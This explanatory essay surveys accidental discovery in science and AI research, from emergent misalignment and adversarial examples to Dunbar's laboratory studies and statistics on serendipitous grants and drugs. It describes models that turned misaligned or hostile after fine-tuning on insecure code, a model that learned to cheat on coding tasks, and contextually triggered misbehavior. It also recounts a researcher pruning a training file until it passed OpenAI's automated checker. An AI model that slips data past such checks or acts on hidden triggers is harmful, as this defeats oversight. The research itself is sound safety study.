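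In late 2024 Betley's team was studying whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training. One idea was to fine-tune a model, or train it a little further, on examples of insecure code and then ask it what kind of code it wrote. The first attempt failed because OpenAI's automatic checker rejected the training file. The team had submitted its paper and could have moved on, but Betley tried again. He removed the examples that looked most suspicious, had another model rate the rest, and looked for the cutoff that would keep as many examples as possible and still get the file past the checker.

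While chatting with the finished model, he asked how aligned it was with human values. It rated itself much lower than the original model had rated itself. His colleague Anna Sztyber suggested testing this by asking for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. They then asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts got a clearly hostile answer.

Betley thinks his team was very lucky. The effect is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so a slightly stricter checker would probably have removed enough examples to hide it. The model gives a bad answer to the final wording of the question about three thoughts only about 5% of the time, and he had asked it far fewer than a hundred times. He doesn't know why he asked about values, since the experiment was about code.

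Nobody seems to have predicted the result. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI and worked on the paper, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he knew of no theory that implied it. Some researchers to whom his team described the set-up without revealing the outcome did not expect it either. In control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and the misalignment mostly disappeared if the users in the examples had asked for insecure code, say for a computer security class.

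Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect under several other kinds of training in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Anthropic found it in a set-up close to its normal training, after a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to Evans, some internal Anthropic models trained to answer every request also turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which nobody had intended. His own group had a second accident of the same sort when a model it had trained on nineteenth-century bird names began to answer as if it were living in that century.

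### Surprises within planned studies

Christian Szegedy of Google found adversarial examples in 2011 while trying to understand how a network recognises images. *What are adversarial examples?*, notes on a Stanford lecture by his co-author Ian Goodfellow, describes how Szegedy altered a picture little by little until the network classified it as a different object. To a person the picture still looked the same, and it would have been easy to put the network's new answer down to a bug.

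Szegedy did nothing with the anomaly for almost two years after he noticed it. He told Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, that the examples were "lying in my drawer" because he was too lazy to publish. Wojciech Zaremba then proposed a joint paper on various oddities of neural networks. Other contributors dropped out because they thought their own material too dull, and *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), ended up mostly about Szegedy's anomaly. An altered image that fooled one network often fooled a separately trained one, so the cause could not be a quirk of a single network. Goodfellow later argued that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, which lets many tiny changes add up to a large one.

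The discovery of adversarial examples probably did not depend on Szegedy's luck. Goodfellow's lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016) lists researchers who set out to fool spam filters in 2004 and neural networks in 2013. But in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow notes that few people cared about such errors while image recognition still performed badly on ordinary pictures. The errors became surprising only once people expected correct answers.

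The "sentiment neuron" is a milder case of accidental discovery. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether a network would learn a useful representation of text as a side effect of predicting it. They trained one for a month only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a classifier to use the network's 4,096 internal units to label reviews as positive or negative, with a penalty for relying on many units. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few. The researchers looked closer and found that a single unit carried almost all the information about sentiment. They could make the network write more positive or negative reviews by overwriting that unit's value.

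The team had been looking for practical success. Their classifier scored 91.8% on a standard test, against a previous best of 90.2%, and needed far fewer labelled examples. In *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, Pearce thinks of the project as "GPT-0", the forerunner of OpenAI's later language models. The single unit, however, was unplanned. It may have strengthened the team's confidence in training ever larger networks to predict text, but it had limits as a guide to how networks work. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) found single neurons harder to interpret than "features", the patterns that researchers extract from the activity of many neurons together.

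### Abilities that users found

The strongest evidence that accidents can improve capability comes from people playing with a finished product. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could not do most simple multiplication when asked directly. In July 2020 early users, some of them playing a text adventure game built on the model, found that it could often reach the right answer if they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Gwern says in *NN Inner Monologue* that nobody had predicted this.

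He explains it with a simple model. If a calculation has *n* steps and the network gets each one right with probability *P*, it gets them all right with probability *P*ⁿ. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, and a small gain per step produces a large gain overall. For a five-step problem, raising *P* from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct answer from about 59% to about 95%.

Academics later called the technique chain-of-thought prompting. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper that made it famous came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and treats this as an example of people learning late what a public model could do. According to Gwern, though, the users had known about it almost from the start, so most of the delay was in wider adoption. Developers now train models to reason this way, and Gwern credited such training with large gains in capability as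 early as 2023.

GPT-3 had several abilities that OpenAI did not expect. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* cites Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, who recalled that the company found unexpected skills in Italian and Python during training. The company learned from a user's tweet that the model could also build websites in JavaScript.

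Still, someone would probably have discovered step-by-step reasoning without those players. Gwern lists several groups that rediscovered it, including the open research collective EleutherAI and more than one academic team. The players' accidental discovery perhaps brought it forward by a year or so.

### Planned search and steady scaling

The best accounting of planned advances is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out which ideas were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed them one at a time from small language models and measured the loss of efficiency. Most of the ideas changed efficiency by less than a factor of two.

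Two changes mattered far more. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. The other was a better rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training data. OpenAI researchers had measured these scaling laws in 2020, but they worked with small models and got the balance wrong, and a DeepMind team corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold, and they attribute 352-fold to the transformer and 3.7-fold to the new rule. Because gains multiply, it is fair to compare them by their logarithms, and on that scale the two changes make up 88% of the total.

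The transformer was designed to improve machine translation, but the size of its benefit was partly accidental. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computation used, from about eightfold in the smallest comparison to an estimated 77-fold at 2017 levels of computation and several hundredfold by 2023.

These figures are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters. They cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, so they leave out step-by-step reasoning. They measure how much each idea helped, so they offer little evidence of how anyone thought of it. Some of the smaller improvements may have been accidental discoveries that nobody reported as accidental.

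Even with those gaps, planned work probably contributed more to capability. Over roughly the same decade, companies deliberately increased the computing power used for training about ten-million-fold. Step-by-step reasoning is the only accidental discovery here of comparable importance. The accidental discoveries contributed more to understanding, especially of how networks fail, because planned efforts to make models better at their tasks were unlikely to reveal adversarial examples or emergent misalignment. Estimating either share as a percentage would require tracing the origins of a random sample of advances.

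### Why software accidents are easier to catch

It is much easier to tell a real effect from an artefact in machine learning than in a biology laboratory. A well-kept log of a training run records the data, the settings and the random numbers it started from, so a researcher can run it again and change one thing at a time. Betley's team could replace its insecure code with secure code and keep everything else the same, and anyone with a single graphics processor can reproduce grokking. By contrast, Pasteur had to keep buying hens for his experiments, and Ronald Hare needed old weather records and a cold laboratory to work out what might have happened to Fleming's plate.

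Repeating a training run does not always give the same result. Evans says that training the same model on the same data several times produces different amounts of misalignment. The largest training runs also cost far too much to repeat out of curiosity.

Software also makes it possible to examine everything. Researchers found the sentiment neuron by looking into an odd detail of one classifier. Later, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. By GPT-4's own scoring, more than 1,000 of the explanations accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. An AI research agent could likewise read every record of every run, but it would still need the research taste to pick out the few that matter.

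### What still hides them

Early stopping is the clearest obstacle to automating such discoveries. It saves money by ending runs that appear to have failed, but like the 48-hour rule for Marshall's plates, it can end an experiment too soon. It would have prevented researchers from seeing grokking. An agent with limited computing power would have a strong reason to use it.

Summary metrics can also miss unexpected behavior. A high score on ordinary photographs does not show whether a model is vulnerable to adversarial examples, because ordinary photographs do not include any. GPT-3's low arithmetic score reflected only one way of asking the questions. Betley's model refused to help with napalm and could easily have passed a standard safety test. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature* that models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests but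 behave badly elsewhere.

Researchers also abandon work that would have led to discoveries. The insecure-code experiment was left in a backlog of failures, and Szegedy set his images aside. An agent could search such leftovers with little effort if somebody kept them, but it would find no result for a training file that had been rejected.

The hardest findings to recover are answers to questions nobody asked. A complete log of the code that Betley's model wrote would not have contained its answers to questions about humanity. Unlike a dead laboratory animal, a saved model can still be tested years later, and an agent could ask it thousands of new questions. But the agent might still miss behavior that appears only in certain contexts. Evans's group trained a model on recipes that were harmless unless they involved seafood, in which case they contained something poisonous. The model gave sensible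 advice when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question specified the maritime industry.

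## Observing scientists at work: what happens to unexpected results

Stories of famous discoveries can't show how often researchers get an unexpected result and do nothing with it. To find out, somebody has to watch research as it happens, before anyone knows which results will matter. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar began doing this in the early 1990s.

### A year in four laboratories

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He used the first four months to get to know the scientists, sit in on their work and read their grant proposals. He found that many of their new ideas arose in the weekly laboratory meeting, where one member presents recent results and the others question them. Scientists think aloud at these meetings, so a tape recorder can capture their reasoning without disturbing it.

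He interviewed each presenter before the meeting to record their hypotheses and predictions, taped the meeting, and interviewed the presenter again afterwards. The first interview matters most because it shows what the scientist expected before hindsight could change their account.

Relying on scientists' memories turned out to be a serious problem. One of the taped meetings produced a discovery, and Dunbar asked the researcher who had presented the work how the discovery came about, first after a week and then after one, three and nine months. The researcher never recalled the analogies people had drawn in the meeting, or that the group had worked out the explanation together. Fleming's much later account of his plate could be wrong in similar ways.

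### What became of 223 surprises

Fugelsang, Dunbar and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 meetings from three molecular biology laboratories. The scientists reported 417 results from 165 experiments, and just over half of the results (223) were not what they had predicted.

| What happened | Results | Share of the 223 |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientists first blamed the method** | 196 | 88% |
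| **They followed the result up** | 154 | 69% |
| **It appeared again** | 84 | 38% |
| **They then explained it with theory** | 51 | 23% |

At first, the scientists usually looked for a mistake, such as the wrong incubation temperature. In most cases they then repeated the experiment, changed the method or looked at similar control conditions. If the surprise came back, they were much more willing to believe it. They offered a theoretical explanation for only 12% of the surprises at first, but for 61% of those that reappeared.

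The scientists' initial suspicion of their methods was often justified. Of the 154 surprises they followed up, 70 did not reappear, and they still blamed the method for 33 of those that did. So about two-thirds of these surprises look like artefacts, although some real effects may have failed to reappear because the scientists had changed the conditions. In interviews, the scientists said they knew how often methods go wrong. Fugelsang and colleagues defend their caution as a safeguard against changing a theory too soon.

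The scientists were less careful with results they had predicted, and usually went straight on to the next planned experiment. An artefact that happened to agree with the hypothesis would have had a good chance of being accepted as a real result.

In a second study, the team tried to reproduce the scientists' behaviour under controlled conditions. Thirty-two participants saw records of patients who had taken a red or a blue pill and judged whether the red one made people happy. Beforehand, they read either that the red pill acted on a brain chemical linked to mood or that it only stopped certain bacteria from multiplying. Participants initially gave too little weight to strong evidence that the antibacterial pill improved mood, but gave it more weight as they saw more patients, up to 40. They were quicker to accept that the pill described as acting on brain chemistry did nothing. People may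 therefore need to see an unexpected effect repeated more times than an unexpected failure before they are convinced.

### Which surprises get attention

In *How Scientists Reason*, Dunbar's student Baker (1994) coded four meetings of one immunology laboratory, in which two researchers presented 70 experimental conditions. The results were unexpected in 27 conditions and expected in 22. The other 21 were mostly exploratory, meaning the presenter had made no prediction.

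The presenters paid attention to their surprises. Baker counted 164 stretches of reasoning about unexpected results and 43 about expected ones. The presenters or their colleagues came up with new hypotheses about 14 of the 27 surprises. But somewhere between four and ten results received most of the attention.

Baker looked for what set those results apart. All six surprises that both contradicted the presenter's hypothesis and came from the main part of the experiment, rather than from a control, led to new hypotheses. So did 6 of the 14 that met only one of these conditions and 2 of the 7 that met neither. The numbers are small, and the results are not independent of one another, as Baker acknowledges. She also warns that ignoring a strange result in a control can be a serious mistake, since such a result may mean that the whole experiment has failed.

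Researchers did not pursue some surprising results because nobody at the meeting could think of an explanation, and others because they did not fit the researcher's goals. One man looking for a cure for a disease did not aggressively pursue a finding with broad theoretical implications. Later analyses by Dunbar's group suggested that timing also mattered. Early in a project, scientists ignored a surprise if it affected only an assumption they had made to get the experiment going, but paid attention if it challenged a central belief of their field. Late in a project, they paid attention to both kinds.

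Baker and Fugelsang and colleagues counted different things, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Baker counted every stretch of discussion, so a few exciting results could dominate her total, while Fugelsang and colleagues counted each result once. She found 161 stretches of reasoning that tried to build theory from an unexpected result and only 18 that tried to explain one away, whereas the scientists in the later study blamed the method for 88% of their surprises. Both patterns could occur in the same laboratory if it dismissed most surprises in a sentence each and spent the rest of the meeting on two or three. Baker had also chosen one of her presenters because he made an important discovery at one of the meetings.

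The number of surprises is also uncertain. Dunbar's chapter appears to describe the same four meetings, with the same 70 conditions, but reports only 18 unexpected results. Baker could identify a prior hypothesis for exactly 18 of her 27, so Dunbar probably classified the other nine as exploratory. Excluding exploratory results, surprises make up 55% of the total by Baker's count and 45% by Dunbar's.

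Not every surprise was a potential discovery, either. In 13 of those 18 cases, the result differed from the prediction only in degree. For example, a molecule that was supposed to protect an organism from radiation worked much better than expected.

### Analogies from near and far

When scientists looked for an explanation, they usually started with similar experiments. *Self-Perpetuating Paradigms* (2005), a blog post by a cognitive psychologist, quotes Dunbar's account of a typical exchange. A scientist has an unexplained band in a test result. A colleague remembers seeing a similar band, suspecting that the sample had degraded, and changing the procedure, after which the band disappeared. The first scientist makes the same change, and it solves the problem.

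Scientists turned to research in other laboratories and mechanisms in other organisms only after a series of surprises. For example, someone might point out how a certain molecule works in the bacterium *E. coli* and suggest that the gene their lab was studying works the same way.

Even these analogies were not very distant. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, of which 40 were within one organism, 57 were with another organism, and only two came from outside biology. One of those two compared a chance laboratory result to a monkey typing Shakespeare, and the scientists used both to explain a point rather than to suggest a hypothesis. For 31 of the 57 comparisons with other organisms, the scientists had searched a computer database for genes with a similar sequence, a step that hardly depends on human imagination.

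The blog post argues that starting with familiar cases can make researchers miss something new. If they explained an earlier result as an experimental error, they will probably explain the new one the same way, even if the first explanation was wrong. That seems right, but starting with familiar cases is also reasonable, because checking for a degraded sample takes much less effort than rethinking how a gene works.

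### When the goal gets in the way

Dunbar also tested how people's goals affect how they respond to unexpected results. In an experiment published in 1993, he had students use a computer-simulated genetics laboratory to investigate how certain genes are controlled. They had all the tools they needed to rediscover the French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod's finding that some genes keep others switched off. But Dunbar first showed them a different mechanism, in which one gene switches others on, and led them to think it was important.

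According to Baker, every student noticed evidence that did not fit, but only about a third found the right answer. Those who kept the original hypothesis distorted the evidence to fit it. Sieck writes in *A Scientific Reasoning Strategy to Make Everyday Discoveries* that some students kept looking for support for the hypothesis they had been given, and none of them found the real mechanism. Others set a new goal of finding the cause of the strange results, and they tended to succeed.

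This comparison alone does not show that changing the goal helped, because the better students may have been more likely to change it. Dunbar's second version of the task is stronger evidence. He altered the simulated genes so that students could find support for their first hypothesis before they had to deal with the remaining discrepancies. About three-quarters of these students found the right answer. Dunbar concluded that students in the first version had been too busy pursuing their original goal to use what they saw.

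All the students in the first version had noticed the anomaly, so better observation would not have helped those who failed. They lacked a reason to stop and work on it. An AI research agent could keep pursuing its assigned goal in the same way.

### The floppy-eared rabbits

In the 1950s two American scientists saw the same anomaly, but only one turned it into a discovery. Lewis Thomas was studying rheumatic fever, an illness that can follow a bacterial infection and damage the heart, skin and joints. Bashyam (2007), in *Lewis Thomas and droopy rabbit ears*, explains that Thomas suspected protein-cutting enzymes of causing the damage. To test this, he injected rabbits with several easily obtained enzymes. None of them produced the damage, but a few hours after an injection of papain, which comes from papaya, the rabbits' ears drooped, and three or four days later they stood up again.

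Aaron Kellner, a pathologist at Cornell who was injecting rabbits with papain for his research on heart muscle, also saw their ears droop. The sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox interviewed both men for their 1958 paper, *The Case of the Floppy-Eared Rabbits*.

Thomas told them that he had pursued the effect eagerly at first. He examined slices of the ears under a microscope for inflammation and dead tissue, and found neither. The cartilage cells looked healthy, and like most scientists at the time, he considered cartilage rather inert and uninteresting. He was also making progress on another problem and had used up all the rabbits he could afford, so he gave up.

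In 1955, when his other research had stalled, Thomas induced the effect again to entertain and puzzle a class of medical students. This time he compared slices from the treated ears with slices from untreated rabbits of the same age and size. The cells were intact, but the treated ears had lost much of their cartilage matrix, the material between the cells that keeps an ear stiff. Thomas said he was ashamed that he had left out so basic a comparison the first time.

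Kellner had also cut sections of the ears. He was interested in muscle, so he looked for changes there, and it did not occur to him that the cartilage might be responsible. His laboratory still used the ears to check whether a batch of papain was potent. He also followed up another unexpected effect, on blood clotting.

Both men were observant and curious enough to notice the ears and examine them, and both started with the same mistaken idea about cartilage. Thomas had the advantage of a class to teach, a gap in his other work and, eventually, a control for comparison. Kellner had other promising research to pursue. He had also already found a practical use for the anomaly, which may have made explaining it seem less necessary.

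The study covers only two people, and they told their stories after Thomas's discovery had become famous. Given how badly Dunbar's researcher remembered a meeting from the week before, some of the details may be wrong. But the study includes Kellner's story and Thomas's abandoned first attempt, which shorter accounts omit. Bashyam's, for example, goes straight from the drooping ears to the missing cartilage.

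Once Thomas knew what papain did, he made rapid progress. He found that vitamin A also makes rabbits' ears droop, and his team later showed that the vitamin releases enzymes that normally stay inside cells. This work helped researchers identify the enzymes that destroy tissue in rheumatoid arthritis.

Thomas came back to the ears when his main research was stuck, and Dunbar's students did better once they had reached their first goal. In both cases, people found it hardest to change direction while they still hoped to reach their original goal.

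### Why scientists are right to ignore most anomalies

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists should leave most anomalies alone. In his view, researchers spend most of their time solving puzzles within a framework they take for granted, which he called a paradigm. No paradigm fits all the evidence, so a scientist who investigated every discrepancy would get very little done. Most discrepancies also turn out to have an ordinary explanation.

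One of his examples is the Moon's orbit. For about sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed rate at which the orbit rotates. Some people proposed changing Newton's law of gravity, but most astronomers kept it. In 1750 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was fine and the earlier calculations were wrong.

A more recent example prompted the blog post on paradigms. In 2005 *Nature* reported that some plants seemed to inherit genes their parents did not have, which would have broken the standard rules of genetics. The post treats this as a case where researchers escaped from their paradigm. It quotes a geneticist who admitted that if red-eyed flies turned up among his white-eyed ones, he would assume that strays had got in and throw them out. A year later, other researchers found that the plants were unusually prone to pollination by their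 neighbours, which could explain the result, so the geneticist's habit of suspecting contamination would have been useful here.

Kuhn did not think there was a general rule for which anomalies deserve attention. Some matter because they challenge a field's basic ideas, and others because they block a practical goal or remain unexplained after every attempt. The scientists Dunbar observed made similar choices, taking surprises about core beliefs seriously and believing a result only after it recurred.

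Kuhn's argument works best for a whole field. An individual can safely ignore an anomaly if somebody else is likely to take it up, as happened with the rabbits. If one of many identical copies of an AI research agent ignored an anomaly, another copy would be less likely to take it up.

### Discoveries that take a group

Copeland, who emphasizes the role of hindsight in serendipity, also argues that an observation becomes a discovery only if a community has the knowledge to make sense of it and is willing to take it up. Copeland therefore objects to treating discovery as the work of one prepared mind.

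Dunbar recorded an example of this. A researcher in the immunology laboratory was studying two kinds of immune cell, one that causes disease in the heart and one that causes disease in the joints. (Dunbar changed the names of the diseases to protect the laboratory.) The researcher expected each kind to go only to the place where it causes disease, but he found both kinds in both places. The director asked how this had happened, and the researcher said he didn't know.

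The director then narrowed the question to what the two kinds of cell had in common that would let them into the heart. This reminded the researcher of a colleague's experiments and gave him an idea. Others built on it, found that it did not explain everything, and tried again. They had been treating getting into an organ and starting a disease there as one process. When they eventually realised that the two had to depend on separate mechanisms, everyone in the room shouted with excitement.

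Such collaboration was common. At one meeting in a laboratory that studied HIV, the presenter drew 11 general conclusions from his data, and his colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. About 30% of the inferences in that laboratory combined ideas from more than one person. Dunbar had no comparison group of scientists working alone, so he could not show that such scientists would have done worse. He concedes that in psychology experiments, groups asked for new ideas usually do no better than individuals. He suspects this is because the participants are strangers working on arbitrary problems, whereas members of a laboratory share goals and much of their knowledge but have different expertise.

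### A fair comparison for AI

Scientists at the good laboratories Dunbar observed initially dismissed most of their surprising results as mistakes, never followed up almost a third, and found a theoretical explanation for fewer than a quarter after seeing them again. People sometimes judge AI systems against an ideal scientist who notices every anomaly and investigates all the important ones, but no laboratory he observed came close to that standard.

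These scientists did, however, follow up more than two-thirds of their surprises. The recordings probably make them look more observant than they were, because they include only what someone chose to present. If Kellner had given a talk about heart muscle, the rabbits' ears might not have counted as a result. Nobody can calculate from these studies how many anomalies scientists fail to notice.

A comparison between AI and people also depends on which people are chosen. Two-thirds of the students failed Dunbar's first gene task, so an AI agent that failed half the time would have beaten them, but this would not show that it could match a leading immunology laboratory. Baker mentions a study in which senior medical students were less likely than junior ones to ignore evidence that contradicted their diagnosis.

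An AI agent's error rate in handling unexpected evidence is therefore hard to interpret without a human error rate on the same task. A useful test would give the agent and human scientists the same data, budget and opportunities to repeat an experiment, and would include many artefacts. It should also count false alarms, because an agent that pursued every surprise would miss no real effects but could waste most of its budget on artefacts.

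## Counting the unexpected: statistics on grants, papers and drugs

Recordings of laboratory meetings show what scientists do with surprising results, but they cover only a few hundred results and end long before anyone knows which ones mattered. To estimate how much of science comes from unplanned findings, researchers have counted much larger numbers of grants, papers and drugs. Each study used a proxy for serendipity, such as a change of topic or an author's mention of luck. The estimates range from about 6% to 50%, mostly because the proxies measure different things.

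### Grants that lead to other topics

The largest count concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest funder of medical research. Its leaders have often resisted pressure to tie money to particular diseases, arguing that research on one disease regularly helps with another. Patient groups that lobby for research on a single disease assume the opposite. In 2014 the economist Bhaven Sampat called serendipity in this sense "a hypothesis, not a fact" and set out to test it.

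A later, bigger test by Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, including Sampat, *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024), compared 90,962 NIH grants from 2008 to 2016, worth $94.1 billion, with the papers that came out of them. The NIH gives each grant about six labels from a list of diseases and research areas, such as "breast cancer" or "genetics", but does not label papers. The team therefore trained a program to predict a grant's labels from the words in its summary, giving less weight to words that turn up in every summary. On grants the program had not seen, the typical overlap with the NIH's labels was 80%. The program then labelled the papers, and the team counted any label that a paper had and its grant lacked as unexpected.

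Suppose the NIH labels a grant "cancer", and the program labels the resulting paper "cancer", "breast cancer" and "genetics". Two of the paper's three categories are then unexpected, although "breast cancer" is hardly a surprise. To deal with such cases, Aslan and colleagues merged 283 categories into 32 groups, based on how often the categories appear on the same grants. "Cancer" and "breast cancer" fall into one group and "genetics" into another, so only one of the paper's two groups is unexpected.

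Before merging, an average of 40% of a paper's categories were unexpected, and 70% of papers had at least one unexpected category. After merging, the figures fell to 33% and 58%. Some of the remaining mismatches must be the program's mistakes, and when the team simulated removing those, the figures fell to 30% and 55%. Two experts classified a small sample by hand, using a different list of diseases, and agreed with the program on 33 of 38 grant-paper pairs.

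Still, only 13% of papers had no category in common with their grant, or 11% after merging. Aslan and colleagues accept that these numbers can support both sides of the old argument.

The study's way of counting papers probably inflates the result. It covers 1.25 million grant-paper pairs but only about 716,000 different papers, because many papers draw on several grants. If a team has one grant for diabetes and another for heart disease, a paper on how the two are connected will seem to stray from both, even if the team planned it from the start.

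### Surprises from targeted calls

If Vannevar Bush was right that tying research to specific goals hinders serendipity, targeted funding should produce fewer unexpected topics. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a narrowly defined area and invites applications, and about 13% of the grants in the study came from such calls.

Papers from these targeted grants were slightly more likely to have unexpected categories. Aslan and colleagues put the gap at between four and five percentage points after adjusting for the grant's size, its number of labels, the institute that funded it and several other differences. The gap shrank to just under three points when they adjusted more fully for the type of grant. The NIH's standard grant, which mostly funds projects that researchers propose themselves, was less likely than other types to lead to unexpected categories.

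Other results in the study slightly support Bush's view. When a grant concerned a specific disease, the share of a paper's categories that were unexpected was three or four percentage points lower. The share was also slightly lower for clinical research, although clinical papers were more likely to have at least one unexpected category.

All these differences are small, and none shows cause and effect. Targeted calls may attract people from outside a field, who bring other interests. Scientists may also describe their work in whatever terms the call requires, then do what they had already planned. In that case, the extra categories would reflect planned work rather than unexpected findings.

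Even so, the evidence suggests that directed research produces surprises too. Yaqub had already argued this from his collection of cases, and a large sample now supports him. This is mildly encouraging for AI research agents, but a scientist with a targeted grant can still publish on something else, while an agent with a single score to maximise has much less freedom.

### Changes of topic that nobody discovered

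The study's main weakness, which its authors acknowledge, is that a topic missing from the grant may not have surprised the researchers. *Why researchers change direction* (Coburn, 2025), which draws on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, describes other reasons for a change of topic. Almost all of the interviewees mentioned serendipity, and several said that it had come out of failure. But they also changed direction because of new collaborators, available funding or the demands of their institutions. Several mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them to work on COVID. In a grant database, the malaria researchers' COVID papers could look like spillovers, though they changed topic because they were told to and not because of a finding.

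Many of those who had changed direction said their funder had given them the freedom to do so. One compared some funders to trains, which reach only the destination on the ticket, and others to jeeps, which can explore. A count of new topics therefore partly measures how much freedom researchers had. Coburn did not try to estimate how often each reason applied, and 21 interviews would have been too few to do so.

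The measure also misses surprises that stay on topic, as in Mertonian serendipity. A paper on Charles Goodyear's rubber would have matched a grant to improve rubber, even though an accident with a stove led to his discovery.

A new topic is also not necessarily a valuable one. When Aslan and colleagues looked only at the most cited 10%, 5% or 1% of papers, their main figures changed by at most 1.4%. Influential papers were therefore about as likely as ordinary ones to differ in topic from their grants. If changes of topic were a good sign of important accidents, and important accidents led to unusually influential papers, we would expect a bigger difference.

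Sampat's 2014 study came closer to measuring value, because he followed grants through to drugs on the market. According to Mark McKenna's review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Sampat linked each grant to its papers, the papers to patents that cited them, and the patents to drugs. Nearly half of the drugs led back to a grant for a different disease, but a patent can cite a paper that contributed very little to the drug. Sampat separately examined drugs based on patents that the NIH researchers themselves owned, where the connection is more direct. Among those he could trace to a grant for a particular disease, 23% were first used against a different one.

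McKenna thinks much of the spillover really is serendipitous, but he raises the same doubt about scientists who apply wherever there is money. He also notes that some NIH institutes cover several diseases or fund basic research not aimed at any particular disease, so they should expect varied output.

### Drugs first meant for something else

Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012), in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, found that serendipity had played a part in the discovery of 84 of 1,437 drugs on the market, or 5.8%. Of these, 31 could be traced to a laboratory incident. The other 53, or 3.7% of all the drugs, had proved useful in patients for a condition other than the one they were developed for. Sildenafil is the usual example of such a drug.

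The authors then added 263 chemical relatives of those 84 drugs that treat the same conditions, which raised the share to 24.1%. Penicillin alone contributed 21 relatives, including ampicillin and amoxicillin. Among cancer drugs, the same procedure gave 35.2% (31 of 88), but only 13 of those 31 had an accident in their own history.

The 5.8% and the 24.1% measure different things. Chemists made the relatives of penicillin on purpose, by modifying a molecule they already knew to be useful, so counting these drugs as accidental discoveries would be misleading. But without the first accident, they would have had nothing to modify, at least for a while. If the list of accidents is right, the 24.1% is therefore a better guide to how much of today's medicine descends from accidents.

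That list is the weakest part of the study. It comes from three books, including *Happy Accidents*, and one paper. Any drug that these sources did not describe as serendipitous counted as planned. The study acknowledges that this must miss accidents nobody reported, but relying on such books also means accepting stories that the laboratory notes might not support. Some of the entries also need not have involved chance. Aspirin is on the list because it proved useful against heart disease as well as pain, but doctors can find a second use for an old drug by deliberately testing it.

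*Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, a more recent study, used explicit criteria instead and found that purely serendipitous discoveries are relatively rare in pharmacology. More often, researchers make an unexpected observation, typically in laboratory animals, and then test it deliberately in patients. Much of the disagreement over how common serendipitous discoveries are arises because some writers count this whole sequence as chance, while others separate the two stages.

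Figures also change as people repeat them. *Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) lists several estimates of the rate of serendipitous discovery, including one "as high as 33%", for which it cites the 2012 drug study. That study gives 24.1% for all drugs and 35.2% for cancer drugs, but not 33%.

### What scientists report about their own work

Another approach is to use scientists' own accounts of their discoveries. *Using 'Citation Classics' to study the incidence of serendipity in scientific discovery* (Campanario, 1996) draws on 205 commentaries from a magazine feature in which scientists described how their highly cited papers came about. The commentaries covered papers among the 400 most cited in recent science. In 17 of them (8.3%), the scientists attributed the discovery to serendipity, according to Ross and colleagues.

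Campanario chose the papers for their citations rather than their stories, which is an advantage of this sample. But the figure still depends on what the authors remembered and thought worth mentioning. Dunbar's researcher misremembered a meeting after a week, and many of these authors were probably recalling events from years earlier.

*Tales of the Unexpected*, a working paper from the publisher Elsevier (Herbert, Plume and colleagues, 2022), gives a rate about twice as high, at 17%, from a 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers. Asking people directly about serendipity invites them to look for it, so the higher rate is not surprising.

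*Predictable serendipity* (2026) finds a similar rate in the historical record, with a moment of serendipity reported in about one in six of more than 750 major discoveries. *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a blog post about the research, says the sample includes all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022, as well as landmark discoveries from science textbooks. This is the best sample of discoveries that clearly mattered, but it has the same problems as the case histories, because it relies on reports of what happened and legends are most likely to grow around famous discoveries.

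Some evidence links serendipity to better research. *Management of science, serendipity, and research performance* (Murayama, Nirei and Shimizu, 2015) analysed surveys of scientists in Japan and the United States and found that projects involving serendipity produced higher-quality research on average. This may be consistent with the finding that highly cited papers stray from their grants no more than others do, because a paper can contain many surprises without changing topic. Scientists may also be more likely to remember a stroke of luck when the project ended well.

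### Where the 30% to 50% comes from

One estimate in circulation is that 30% to 50% of scientific discoveries are accidental. Times Higher Education, for example, reports that serendipity may be behind up to 50% of discoveries, but credits the estimate only to "some observers".

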